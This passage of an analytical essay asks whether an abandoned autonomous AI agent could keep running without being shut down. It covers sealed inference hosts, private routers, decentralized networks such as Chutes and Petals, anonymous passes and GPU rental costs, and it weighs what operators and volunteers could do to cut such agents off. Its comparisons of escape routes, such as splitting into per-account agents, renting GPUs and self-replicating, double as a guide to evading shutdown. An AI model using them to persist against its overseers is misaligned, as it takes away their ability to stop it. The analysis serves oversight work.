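2. The enclave's hardware calculates a measurement, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software loaded there. It signs a report containing the measurement, the random number and the enclave's public key. The signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
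3. The program checks the signature and the random number, which rules out an old report. It also checks that debugging is off and that the measurement is the one it expects.
4. It encrypts the complaint so that only this enclave can decrypt it.
5. The host passes the encrypted text to the enclave, which decrypts it, runs the model and encrypts the answer.
6. The program decrypts the answer.

The operator sees encrypted text, its length, the time, the account and the number of tokens to bill. It can't read the request, so it can't search it for a known agent's instructions or give police readable text under a warrant.

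An attestation proves which code is running, but not that the code is harmless. If the enclave's software copied every prompt to a disk, the attestation would still be valid. To rule this out, someone has to read the source code and confirm that building it produces the measurement in the attestation. Researchers have also extracted secrets from enclaves by exploiting flaws in the hardware.

The performance overhead varies widely. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same work on one machine with the protection on and off. A well-configured system lost 1–3% of its throughput, while standard software lost 30–40%. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, which would benefit from a low figure. On an H200 chip, *EnclaveX* (2026) found a 35–63% overhead in tokens per second. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference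 on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that a larger model could also reach the machine's limit with fewer simultaneous requests.

If a host passed the whole cost on, an agent's $10 daily bill would rise to about $10.30 with a 3% loss or $16.70 with a 40% loss. The larger bill would bankrupt an agent that earns $12 a day, while the smaller one would hardly affect it.

### Sealing the router

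A sealed host doesn't protect a customer from a router that reads the traffic before it gets there. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, built a router called AEGIS whose operator can't read the traffic. Only a relay of 851 lines of code runs inside an enclave. An ordinary server around it checks the customer's key, picks an account at a provider and handles billing, but never receives readable text. A small program on the customer's machine checks the enclave first and sends nothing if the check fails. The relay then forwards the text unchanged, and only to destinations listed in its measured code, so the operator can't divert it.

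Xie and colleagues tried four kinds of attack that a malicious router could use, including rewriting an agent's commands and copying its passwords. All four worked against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS.

The protection adds very little delay. AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, compared with 3.7 for the same relay without an enclave. It added 52 milliseconds to a one-megabyte request. An agent's request of 20,000 tokens is about a tenth of that size, so a programming job of 300 rounds would take less than 16 seconds longer.

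The remaining weaknesses are more serious:

- The model provider still receives readable text, unless it uses an enclave too. Xie and colleagues describe how to connect sealed routers in a chain, but their prototype doesn't do it.
- The operator sees the size and timing of each piece of an answer as the model produces it. These can be enough to reconstruct some of the text, and an operator can practise on traffic from its own accounts.
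- Customers depend on somebody spotting bad code. Xie and colleagues planted ten faults and asked two programming agents to find them. Claude Code found all ten, but OpenAI's Codex missed two.
- The design assumes that the enclave hardware itself is sound.

A sealed router makes a known agent harder to find, because one search at an ordinary router would cover all the hosts behind it. But AEGIS is designed to let its operator see the customer's key. If the host is unsealed, it can recognise the agent's instructions and report the request to the router, which can find and close the account. Neither company could do this alone. If the host is also sealed, both companies depend on an outsider, such as a victim or a server company, to identify the agent.

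### What Venice and Cohere sell

Venice sells access to models under four levels of protection, which Venice AI's *Privacy* sets out. The level depends on the model.

| Mode | Who could read the prompt | What the customer relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | Venice and the model's provider | Venice not passing on the customer's identity |
| Private | Venice and the host, while processing it | A contract against keeping it |
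| Trusted execution environment | Venice, on the way to the enclave | Venice's policy, then the hardware |
| End-to-end encrypted | Only the enclave | The hardware and the customer's own checks |

Venice doesn't store prompts or answers in normal use. It may keep account or wallet identifiers, network addresses, the time and model of each request, token counts, bills and request numbers. Venice AI's *Where do you save my personal information and conversation of data?* says that two outside companies handle registered users' logins and email addresses. Venice lists abuse prevention as one of its uses of metadata, but its privacy documentation doesn't define abuse or give grounds for closing an account.

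Its open models include GLM, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and Venice Uncensored. OpenClaw's *Venice AI* offers a ready-made plugin that lets an OpenClaw agent use the service with little setup. According to AI Productivity, the two enclave modes launched with eleven open models, including Venice Uncensored, on hardware operated by NEAR AI Cloud and Phala Network. A customer could therefore get all three promises in a single request.

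"Uncensored" can describe the host or the model. Developers train most models to refuse some requests, and a host may add its own filter. Dataconomy reports that Venice adds no restrictions beyond those in the models it offers, and paying users can turn off a setting called "Safe Venice". Anyone with the weights can also retrain an open model to refuse less, and a host can then sell that version.

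Removing content limits affects what an agent can do more than how hard it is to stop. An abandoned agent doing harmless work will probably never trigger a filter. If an agent commits fraud, refusals slow it down and cost it money, and a host that counts refusals might notice the account.

End-to-end encryption also works less well for agents than for people asking questions. When it is on, Venice has to disable web search, memory and some tool use, because these features need readable text outside the enclave. Venice's sample code encrypts the standing instructions and the user's messages but not the model's earlier answers, which an agent resends every round. Venice could therefore still read much of the work of an agent built on that code.

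Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, sells sealed inference to businesses that have compliance rules to meet. The technology is much the same as Venice's, but the customers want it for very different reasons. According to Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*, the service decrypts prompts only inside the enclave, using keys that Cohere never receives. The company that owns the machines can't read the prompts either. Customers can check the enclave's code themselves.

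### Why customers want secrecy

Lawyers and doctors can't meet their duties of confidentiality by relying on a host's good intentions. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an analysis from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that a company can promise not to train on a customer's data and still keep it. In a copyright suit brought by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero retention, because it had never stored their data.

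The same protection helps against governments and thieves. A host that can't read requests can't tell a government which customers write about a banned opposition party. Theft by intermediaries is also a known danger, since Liu and colleagues caught some routers using credentials from the traffic they handled.

Customers have given up good models to protect their data. When Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, many businesses declined to use it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs an AI benchmark, cancelled its verified tests of the model to avoid exposing its private questions.

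Anthropic had expected to lose business, but called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests", Axios reports. The company says it has seen substantial evidence of attempted misuse, from ordinary fraud to agents carrying out destructive cyberattacks on their own. Its announcement includes no figure for how many of these attempts it caught through retained records, so outsiders can't judge how much the rule improved safety.

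Anthropic softened the rule within about three months. It announced a replacement that leaves the records with the customer, and offered eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the new system was ready. A host selling the same Kimi model as two dozen competitors has little chance of making customers accept 30-day retention on its own, since Anthropic couldn't do so with one of the strongest models on the market.

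### Limits, deposits and request numbers

A sealed host can still count and cap the tokens each account uses. A thousand agents sharing one account would soon hit the cap, but they could avoid it if each had its own account.

Per-account caps work only if opening an account costs money, and a wallet address is free. A host could ask for a refundable deposit of, say, $50 per account. An honest customer would barely notice this, but an agent running a thousand copies, each with its own account, would have to tie up $50,000.

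Request numbers allow a more precise response. Suppose a server company finds an abandoned agent's program and a log that records the request number for each request the agent sent. If Venice has kept those numbers with its billing records, it can find and close the account without decrypting anything. Venice's enclaves can also sign their answers, so Venice could check that the log was genuine before acting on it, and avoid cutting off an innocent customer because of a forged log.

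Existing usage caps, request numbers and signed answers were built for billing, support and privacy. Using them against agents would mostly require staff and a complaints procedure.

### Checks inside the sealed environment

A host that searches for passages from known agents' files could also move that search into the enclave, where the software would report to the operator only that an account had matched.

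OpenAI and Anthropic are developing related systems for closed models, though neither requires an enclave. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across a customer's related requests. The text stays on servers the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys the customer controls. OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of a problem. OpenAI was testing this with early customers in August and now lists it in its API documentation as an option with extra technical requirements.

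Anthropic planned to replace its retention rule with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, introduced in phases from autumn 2026. The system scans a rolling window of traffic, which can be kept in the customer's own cloud storage, and sends alerts to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. This suits a customer with a security team, such as a bank. If an agent has been abandoned, no person would read its alerts, though the agent itself might.

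*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* argues that a company's software can still read text hidden from its staff, because the software has to decrypt the text to scan it. Neither company had published an independent audit of its design when the analysis appeared in August.

If a sealed host uses an alarm triggered by the text, it breaks a condition of Xie and colleagues' proof of privacy. The proof requires that everything the operator learns depend only on things like size, timing and token counts. The alarm reveals very little about customers whose prompts don't match, but they need to know what the software checks for.

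A host could make the list of passages part of the enclave's measured code, so that customers can inspect it. Agents could then read it too, and every addition would change the measurement and force customers to approve a new version. If the host loads the list separately, it can add a newly discovered agent within minutes, but it could use the same mechanism to search for a banned pamphlet. An independent body might approve the list, though this would add some delay. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk on this kind of system, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the difficulties. Venice's privacy documentation describes no check of this kind.

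### Proving identity without revealing the request

A host may only need to know that a real person is behind a request, not which person. The cryptographer David Chaum described the basic method, called a blind signature, in the early 1980s. An identity checker verifies someone once and signs a batch of digital passes without seeing their serial numbers. The person's program later sends a pass with each request. The host can tell that the signature is genuine and that nobody has used the pass before, but even if the host and the checker share their records, they can't tell whose pass it is.

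Apple already uses blind signatures to authorise requests to Private Cloud Compute, its sealed inference service, without linking them to a particular user.

Passes could limit the size of an agent population. If each verified person received a thousand single-use passes a day, a thousand agents each making a thousand requests a day would need the passes of a thousand people. But an agent that still had access to its owner's passes could keep using them for as long as the checker issued more, and people could sell theirs. The host also couldn't close the account behind a bad request, because it wouldn't know which account that was. Cryptographers have designed versions that let a host block whoever used a reported pass without learning their name. Venice's documentation mentions only API keys, accounts and wallets.

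## Decentralized networks that serve models

Venice and Cohere are companies, so a victim or a court can ask them to close an account even if they can't read the account's requests. A permissionless network lets anyone join as a supplier or customer without an operator's approval. Its supporters hope that victims and courts will have no one they can ask to close an account.

Decentralized networks use two designs. In a whole-model network, each supplier runs a complete copy of a model, and the network assigns requests and rewards. In a split-model network, each machine holds some of the model's layers, so a request has to pass through many machines. Layers are the successive calculations that turn text into a prediction of the next token.

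### A request on Chutes

Chutes is a whole-model network built on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays people in its own crypto token, TAO, for work such as running AI models. Suppose the shop's email agent uses it. Chutes' *Confidential Compute for AI Inference* (2025) describes most of the route:

1. The agent's program sends its text to Chutes' gateway with an API key, as it would to any host.
2. The gateway checks the account and forwards the request, encrypted, to a supplier that runs the model.
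3. The supplier's machine decrypts the request inside a trusted execution environment.
4. The model writes an answer, and the software attaches a verification code to each token.
5. The encrypted answer returns through the gateway, and Chutes charges the account.

Customers can pay by card, bank transfer or crypto through Stripe, or directly in TAO, and Chutes no longer has a free tier.

Suppliers earn newly issued crypto tokens. Programs called validators score each supplier on uptime, speed, reliability, the range of models it serves and the cost-efficiency of its hardware, and the worst performers lose their place. TAO Daily's *How a Handful of Idealists Built the World's Largest Open-Source Inference Provider*, an enthusiastic account of a talk by a Chutes developer, counts about 50 suppliers with thousands of GPU instances. Some are ordinary data centres with spare capacity; one that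 has rented out 900 of its 1,000 chips can use the other 100 for Chutes.

The models are recent enough to run an agent. In November 2026, Chutes added GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K2.7 Code. The example agent's 20 million tokens would cost about $9 a day at the August price for DeepSeek V4 Flash given in *Last Week in Chutes* (Khan, 2026).

Chutes is small compared with the largest hosts. Its promotional *Brief 012* reports a peak of nearly 160 billion tokens in a day. *From Volume to Value* (Agar, 2026) reports that volume then fell by 45% in six weeks in early 2026, as Chutes cut off free and loss-making use. The three largest cuts totaled about 40 billion tokens a day. If they explain most of the fall, about 50 billion a day remained, enough for 2,500 of the example agents. ChainCatcher, a crypto news site, reports a total of 91 trillion tokens since Chutes launched. OpenRouter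 now carries that many in less than four days.

Chutes serves models at an ordinary speed. R1T2 Chimera, a model built from three DeepSeek models, processed 933 billion input tokens and generated 84 billion output tokens there, with an average latency of 2.57 seconds, according to TAO Daily's *TNG Technology’s R1T2 Chimera Hits One Trillion Tokens, Spotlights Chutes*.

### A request through a split model

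Petals, a research project, pools GPUs that volunteers own. *Parallax* (2025), which presents a later system of the same type, describes how Petals divided BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, among its participants. If ten volunteers each held a tenth of the layers, a request would go like this:

1. The agent's program finds machines that hold the layers it needs, using a directory that the participants maintain together.
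2. It converts its text into lists of numbers and sends them to the first machine.
3. That machine runs its layers and passes the results to the next, and so on through all ten.
4. The program uses the final result to choose one token, then sends that token through all ten machines to get the next.

Petals has no accounts and doesn't charge, so there is no API key to cancel.

### Why splitting is slow

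Each output token depends on the one before it, so the first machine can't start on the second token until the first has been through every stage. With ten stages and 50 milliseconds between them, the network alone adds:

10 × 0.05 seconds = 0.5 seconds per token

An answer of 400 tokens takes at least 200 seconds, however fast the GPUs are. An agent sending one request at a time could make at most 432 a day, less than half the thousand in the earlier examples.

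A delay of 50 milliseconds is reasonable for machines far apart. *DeServe* (2025) puts the delay between the American coasts at about 60 milliseconds. It also calculates that a model with 70 billion parameters fits on two H100s but needs eight RTX 4090s, which are gaming cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. The table assumes that every card is in a different home, with a 50-millisecond delay between each card and the next.

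| Model | Gaming cards needed | Network delay per token | Delay for 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, two bytes each | 8 | 0.4 seconds | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, half a byte per parameter | 59 | 2.95 seconds | about 20 minutes |

A programming job of 300 rounds on Kimi K3.1 Pro would spend about four days waiting for the network.

Input is easier because the program already has all of it, so the machines can process many tokens in one pass. But they have to move a lot of data. In a typical model of 70 billion parameters, the intermediate result for each token is about 16 kilobytes. A request of 20,000 tokens therefore sends about 330 megabytes from each machine to the next, which takes 26 seconds at 100 megabits per second. If the machines have kept their calculations from the previous round, they only have to send results for the new text.

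Handling many requests at once keeps the machines busy while data travels, but each customer still waits as long. *DeServe* found that total output also fell by 58% when machines across the United States shared a model using standard software, compared with the same system in one place. Its improvements are meant for offline work, where nobody is waiting for an answer. *Parallax* criticises Petals for having no overall scheduler and reports better speeds with one, but the largest models it tested had tens of billions of parameters.

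Another remedy is speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together. If four guesses in a row are right, the half-second trip yields four tokens. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) found that sending all the guesses over slow connections can take so long that the system generates tokens more slowly than it would without guessing.

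Whole-model networks avoid nearly all of this delay because each model runs in one place. That makes them the more realistic fallback for an agent that has lost its host, provided their suppliers actually run the models they advertise.

### Checking what a supplier ran

A supplier paid to run a large model can save money by running a smaller one, or by storing the large model's parameters less precisely. The supplier may be anonymous, so the network can't rely on a contract or reputation and has to check the work.

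A full cryptographic proof would show that the supplier ran the model correctly, but it can take hundreds of seconds per query for a model with billions of parameters, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own method takes less computation. The supplier commits to a record of its whole calculation that it can't alter later, then reveals a few values that the verifier picks at random.

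In *TOPLOC* (2025), the supplier records a fingerprint, which is a compact summary of the model's intermediate numbers, and a verifier with the same weights reruns the calculation to check that it matches. The verifier already has the finished answer, so it can process all the tokens together instead of one at a time. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which trained a model with help from untrusted machines, reports that these checks ran up to 100 times as fast as the original work. Verifiers can reduce the work further by checking only a random sample.

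If a supplier cheats on one answer in ten, and each check is perfect, 44 random checks will catch it 99% of the time:

1 − 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.99

Detection deters cheating only if the supplier has something to lose. If cheating saves half a cent per answer and the network checks 1% of answers, the penalty for each cheat caught has to exceed 50 cents. A supplier that can rejoin for free under a new name could ignore a penalty of any size.

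The published evidence is best for small and medium-sized models. *VeriLLM* (2025) concludes in its security analysis that recomputing a supplier's work exposes a switch to 8-bit numbers, but only under stated assumptions about how verifiers calibrate the test. *IMMACULATE* (2026) tested an audit against swaps such as replacing the 70-billion-parameter Llama with the 8-billion one. It left out swaps between mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, because the larger versions cost too much to run. An agent would probably want one of DeepSeek's or Moonshot's largest models, which are mixture-of-experts models.

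Chutes asks suppliers at random moments for a hash of a random slice of the model's weights, ties the code on each token to an exact model version, and verifies the hardware. It automatically removes suppliers that fail a check or don't respond. Some of the checking software is closed-source, and in August 2026 Chutes was still finishing tools that would let outsiders verify its sealed machines. Chutes gives no figures for how many cheats it catches. engy, a newer Bittensor service that runs models on consumer GPUs, enforces TOPLOC and is still introducing recomputation audits.

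None of these methods checks the customer.

### Who could still refuse an agent

According to TAO Daily, the Chutes team wants the network to belong to its community and become as unstoppable as Bitcoin. For now, the network depends on several parties that a government could contact.

| Party | Could it refuse one customer? | Has it done so? |
|---|---|---|
| Chutes' website and gateway | Yes | It has restricted groups of customers to save money; no known ban of one customer for misuse |
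| Validators | Only if they also carry customers' requests | No known case |
| Chutes Global Corp, which develops the software | Yes, through the gateway or the software | It has withdrawn models, but from everyone or from whole groups |
| Main holders of the crypto tokens | No, but they could weaken the whole network | No known case |
| Data centres | No, but they could disconnect a supplier | No known case |

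The gateway has the most direct control. Chutes keeps quotas and permissions for each account, and it has used usage data to act against unwanted customers. In *Community Announcement* (Agar, 2026), Chutes disclosed that one subscriber paying $20 a month had used $6,488 worth of inference in 30 days. It capped subscribers' usage at five times what they paid and charged the normal price beyond that. Three or four companies had also been running their business traffic through the $20 plan, and Chutes changed its subscriptions to stop them. Chutes made these changes to control costs, but it could use the same records and controls to close an abandoned agent's account.

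A validator that only scores suppliers never deals with customers, but on Chutes, requests reach suppliers through a validator's proxy, so whoever runs the proxy could drop a particular customer's requests.

The company can also change what suppliers in the sealed part of the network run, because their machines accept only software that Chutes has signed. It could add a search for a known agent's files, and all of those suppliers would have to run it. The company has already used this control to drop models. TAO Daily's *Jon Durbin Explains Chutes’ Next Phase as the GPU Market Tightens* reports that models unable to run in trusted hardware were to leave the platform. Somebody still holds the signing key, though the right person to call may be harder to find because Chutes describes itself as having no CEO or central decision maker.

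Token holders have less targeted influence. Learn Bittensor's *Chutes* reports that the network receives 14.77% of Bittensor's newly issued crypto tokens. If holders moved their money to other Bittensor projects, Chutes' suppliers would earn less and some would leave, which would affect every customer.

The Opentensor Foundation, which developed Bittensor, halted all transactions on the Bittensor blockchain in July 2024 after thieves took about $8 million from users' wallets. Another halt today would interrupt suppliers' rewards, but Chutes could probably keep selling inference for a while because it also takes ordinary payments through Stripe.

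Data centres can disconnect a supplier's machines, but they can't pick out one customer's encrypted requests. Chutes also depends on chip makers, because it checks its sealed machines against Intel's keys and Nvidia's attestations. Those companies could in principle stop vouching for a supplier's hardware.

Chutes gets some of its customers through OpenRouter, a router that can disconnect hosts. In November 2026, OpenRouter disconnected three hosts after a security researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to find out which hosts leaked them. According to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026), one was apparently Phala, which sells only sealed inference.

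The operator of such a network can therefore cut off a customer, although nobody can shut off the suppliers. If one of the 50 suppliers leaves, the others can take over its work, but a customer whose key Chutes cancels loses access to all 50 at once. Chutes' gateway is about as useful as DeepInfra's for stopping a single agent. Eigen Labs' *Cost-Efficient Private AI Inference on Verified Macs* describes Darkbloom, a similar network of privately owned computers that also relies on a coordinator to match customers with suppliers.

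That could change if many gateways shared the same machines. In October 2026, a gateway called SayGM began reselling Chutes' models alongside Claude and GPT, so an agent that Chutes refused might return through SayGM's account. Khan describes a more ambitious plan for a federation of providers in the United States, Britain and Singapore, all using the same GPUs. If one country restricted a model, the provider there would stop serving it and give its share of computing power to a provider that could still serve it lawfully. The plan concerns restricted models, but a customer refused by one provider could also apply to another. Each provider would still have to obey its own country's orders, so a cutoff would take three decisions instead of one.

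### Refusal in a split network

Petals has no gateway to close, but it needs a working machine for every part of the model. Suppose 30 machines serve a model in ten stages, with three machines at each stage, and each machine independently refuses an agent half the time. The agent gets an answer only if at least one machine at every stage accepts it:

P(agent loses service) = 1 − (1 − 0.5³)¹⁰ ≈ 74%

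If each of the 30 machines ran the whole model, stopping it would require all 30 to refuse, and the chance of that is about one in a billion. So splitting a model lets small groups of volunteers stop it by refusing, which they couldn't do in a whole-model network. If only one machine holds a particular layer, its owner can stop the model for everybody by switching that machine off.

Refusing one agent half the time would be hard in practice. Most volunteers see only intermediate numbers and a network address, and an agent can change its address. Someone would have to identify the agent and then persuade volunteers in several countries to refuse it.

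An agent that ran its own model wouldn't need these networks. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, warn that small models spreading across hijacked household devices would have no central point to shut off, though the population might take days to double.

### Moltbunker

Moltbunker, the project that prompted eggsyntax's essay, appeared in early February 2026. It advertised hosting where agents could copy themselves and nobody could delete them. Michael Riegler, a security researcher at Simula Research Laboratory in Oslo, looked into it within a day. In Science News Explores' *Bots have their own social network, and it’s worrying experts*, he says it looked like a sophisticated crypto scam. He expected its promoters to advertise it to agents as a way to survive, then keep the money the agents paid.

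The public evidence supports his suspicion. Moltbunker had published some code, but it had no working demonstration online, and the website of the company supposedly behind it had almost no content. Moltbunker is therefore poor evidence that anyone has built unstoppable hosting for agents, though its software could still turn out to work.

Even a working Moltbunker would have replaced only the server, so most agents that used it would still have had to buy inference.

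## Renting GPUs to run a model without a host

An agent that every host has refused could rent GPUs and run a model itself. It would need a machine with enough memory, the model's weights, software to serve the model, and money for the rent. The weights and software are free to download. How hard it is to get the machine and the money depends mostly on the model's size.

### How much memory a model takes

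The memory for the weights is easy to work out:

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with a trillion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 500 GB. Eight 80 GB GPUs, the usual number in one server, hold 640 GB, so the model fits with 140 GB to spare.

Real files are larger, because developers keep some parts of a model at higher precision. The formula gives 1,400 GB for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, but Hyperstack, a GPU cloud, downloaded the weights and measured 1,561 GB. Kimi K3.1 Pro's files are the same size, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026). If a trillion-parameter model's files exceeded the formula's figure by the same proportion, eight 80 GB GPUs would have only about 80 GB of memory left after loading them.

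The agents need that space for prompt caching. The server keeps its saved calculations for each agent there, in the KV cache. *TripleKV* (2026) measured the caches of 20 agents working at the same time at 136 GB, nearly four times the space available for them on the GPU. Cache sizes differ a lot between models, but at that rate 140 GB would hold the caches of about 20 agents, and 80 GB about 12.

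| Model | Parameters | Weights at about 4 bits | GPUs that hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 17.5 GB | One, even a 24 GB gaming card |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 230 billion | 115 GB | Two with 80 GB |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | Eight with 80 GB, narrowly |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1,561 GB (measured) | Eight B300s with 288 GB |

Thunder Compute, which rents GPUs, lists a server of A100s or H100s as enough for Kimi K2.6. vLLM is a free program for serving models. Its *Kimi K2.5* tested a model of the same size with more memory, using eight H200s with 141 GB each. For Kimi K3, vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) recommends eight B300s or eight of AMD's MI355X chips. Moonshot AI itself recommends 64 or more chips, presumably to handle a host's traffic.

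### What each size can do

An agent running Kimi K3.1 Pro would give up very little performance. 字母榜's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line tasks, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5.

A trillion-parameter model is probably good enough for the long-running agents that eggsyntax described. Together AI reports that on coding benchmarks Kimi K2.6 matches or beats Claude Opus 4.6, the closed model that in February could handle tasks of about twelve hours. That comparison may be too favorable, because Together sells Kimi K2.6 and coding benchmarks tend to overstate the abilities of open models. Together's figures for Kimi K2.7 Code, a later model of the same size, include what appears to be a test of agents that run around the clock. Kimi K2.7 Code scored 46.9 on it, a little behind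 Claude Opus 4.8 at 50.4 and GPT-5.5 at 52.8.

The evidence for mid-sized models is thinner. According to Brain Drip, an obscure website, MiniMax M2.5 fixed 80.2% of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. CoreWeave gives the same score for Kimi K2.6, which has more than four times as many parameters. The tie suggests that both models could do paid programming jobs. But the bugs in that test are self-contained, so the score is much weaker evidence that the smaller model could manage its own money and servers for a month.

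GMI Cloud, another company that rents out GPUs, claims that models small enough for one GPU cover most of what most teams need. That may well be true for tasks like sorting customer email. An agent that fell back on such a model might keep running but struggle to earn enough to pay for the GPU.

### What the rent comes to

Eight GPUs at $2 to $3 an hour each cost $384 to $576 a day. In mid-October 2026, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour on an index of actual rentals, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At $2.74, eight H100s cost $526 a day. The example agent spends $10 a day on tokens, so 53 such agents would have to share the machine for renting to cost no more than buying tokens.

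The table repeats the calculation for the other models. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) gives the A100 prices, and *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the B300 price.

| Model size | Machine | Rent per day | Agents needed to match $10 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion | One A100 at $1.35 an hour | $32 | 4 |
| 230 billion | Two A100s at $2.70 an hour together | $65 | 7 |
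| 1 trillion | Eight H100s at $2.74 an hour each | $526 | 53 |
| 2.8 trillion | Eight B300s at $10.85 an hour each | $2,083 | 209 |

Prices for the same chip vary widely. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives $47.76 an hour, or $1,146 a day, for a prepaid block of eight H100s at Amazon. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) lists Google's on-demand price for eight at $88.49 an hour, or $2,124 a day. An agent that could rent only from Google would need 212 others to share the cost.

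The $10 benchmark can also make renting look like a better deal than it is. Together AI charges 2.9 cents for a typical coding request to Kimi K2.7 Code, with 80,000 to 100,000 input tokens. At that rate, about 32 cents per million tokens, the example agent's bill would fall to $6.50 a day, and the break-even point on H100s would rise to about 80 agents.

For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the number of agents at which renting GPUs costs the same as using a host depends on how the host charges for repeated text. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives Moonshot's prices as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. An agent making a thousand requests a day, each with 20,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens, would cost $44 a day at full price, and renting B300s would break even at 47 agents. If 90% of the input were repeated text billed at a tenth of the input price, each agent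 would cost $11.60 a day, and renting would break even at 180 agents.

### How many agents one machine can serve

It is doubtful that 53 agents can share eight older GPUs, because *TripleKV*'s cache sizes suggest room for only twelve to twenty. A server can take on more, but when an agent pauses to use a tool, the server may discard that agent's cache to make room for another, then redo the whole calculation when the first one returns. *CONCUR* (2026) describes how this can spread until the machine spends most of its effort repeating work. *ThunderAgent* (2026) ran many agents on sixteen H100s and found that the problem made requests take up to 7.14 times as long. In the setup that *Inside the Trap* (2026) studied, output peaked at 24 sessions and fell as more were added.

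Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, measures capacity directly by replaying recorded coding sessions and counting how many agents a machine can serve at an acceptable speed. NVIDIA reports the result for DeepSeek V4 Pro on the H200 as 1.4 agents per GPU, or about eleven on a machine with eight. The median pause between requests from these agents is about a second, while the example agent makes a request only every 86 seconds. At the benchmark's speed of 30 tokens a second, an answer of 400 tokens takes 13 seconds, plus up to 10 for the model to start, so one benchmark agent does the work of roughly four to six example agents. Eight H200s could therefore serve roughly 40 to 65 example agents. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) cautions that Artificial Analysis configured the H200 itself, without a vendor's tuning, so a skilled operator might do better.

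A second estimate is lower. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, found that an H200 running Kimi K2.6 processes 974 tokens a second while giving each user 30 a second. If the 974 figure counts both input and output, eight H200s handle 673 million tokens a day, enough for 34 example agents. Reusing calculations for repeated text would raise the number.

Eight H200s cost $695 a day at the price Mills gives. If 34 to 65 agents share them, each agent's share is about $11 to $20 a day, compared with $6.50 to $10 for tokens bought from a host. Renting older GPUs is therefore possible but usually more expensive than buying tokens, even for a group that uses the machine's full capacity.

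With the newest machines, renting can cost less than using a host. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* describes eight B300s serving 384 coding agents at once, with 91% of the repeated text still in the GPUs' own memory. If 384 agents split the $2,083 daily rent, each pays $5.42 a day. A thousand agents would need three such machines, which would cost about $6,250 a day, compared with $10,000 at hosts.

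The saving depends on configuring the model well and keeping the machine fully used. Artificial Analysis describes dozens of tuning decisions and reports that settings for DeepSeek V4 Pro were improving almost daily after its release. Running a hundred agents on the same B300s would cost $21 per agent.

### Who rents out GPUs

The rental market has three main kinds of supplier.

| Supplier | Typical H100 price per hour | Supply and reliability | What it can see |
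|---|---|---|---|
| Large clouds, such as Amazon and Google | $6 to $11 | Most machines and steady service, but new accounts usually have to apply for large GPU servers | Account, bill, network traffic; normally not the programs |
| Specialist GPU clouds | $2.70 to $4 | Good service, but popular chips sell out | Much the same, and less on a machine leased whole |
| Peer-to-peer marketplaces, such as Vast.ai and Akash | $1.50 to $2.75 | Varies with the owner of each machine | The marketplace sees the account or wallet; the owner controls the hardware |

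Large clouds are the most awkward option for an unsupervised agent because they are expensive and customers must apply for a large GPU server, which gives staff a chance to ask what it is for. Specialist clouds sell convenience. Massed Compute's *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand* advertises a machine in about 90 seconds with no contract, and customers can also order through an API or through MCP, a standard that lets AI agents use outside services. The company's cheapest GPU costs 43 cents an hour, or about $10 a day, so a lone agent could stop paying for tokens and instead rent a small machine to run a weak model. Single-tenant physical servers, which the company sells for extra privacy, take one to three days to set up.

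A marketplace matches customers with independent owners of machines, so prices are often low but quality is uneven. *GPU Cloud Comparison 2026* warns that the owners on Vast.ai vary in consistency. Akash, another marketplace, offers an H100 at $2.73 an hour, almost exactly the going rate at specialist clouds, according to its own guide, Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*. Unless a rented machine has a trusted execution environment, its owner may be able to read whatever is on it, including the key to an agent's wallet.

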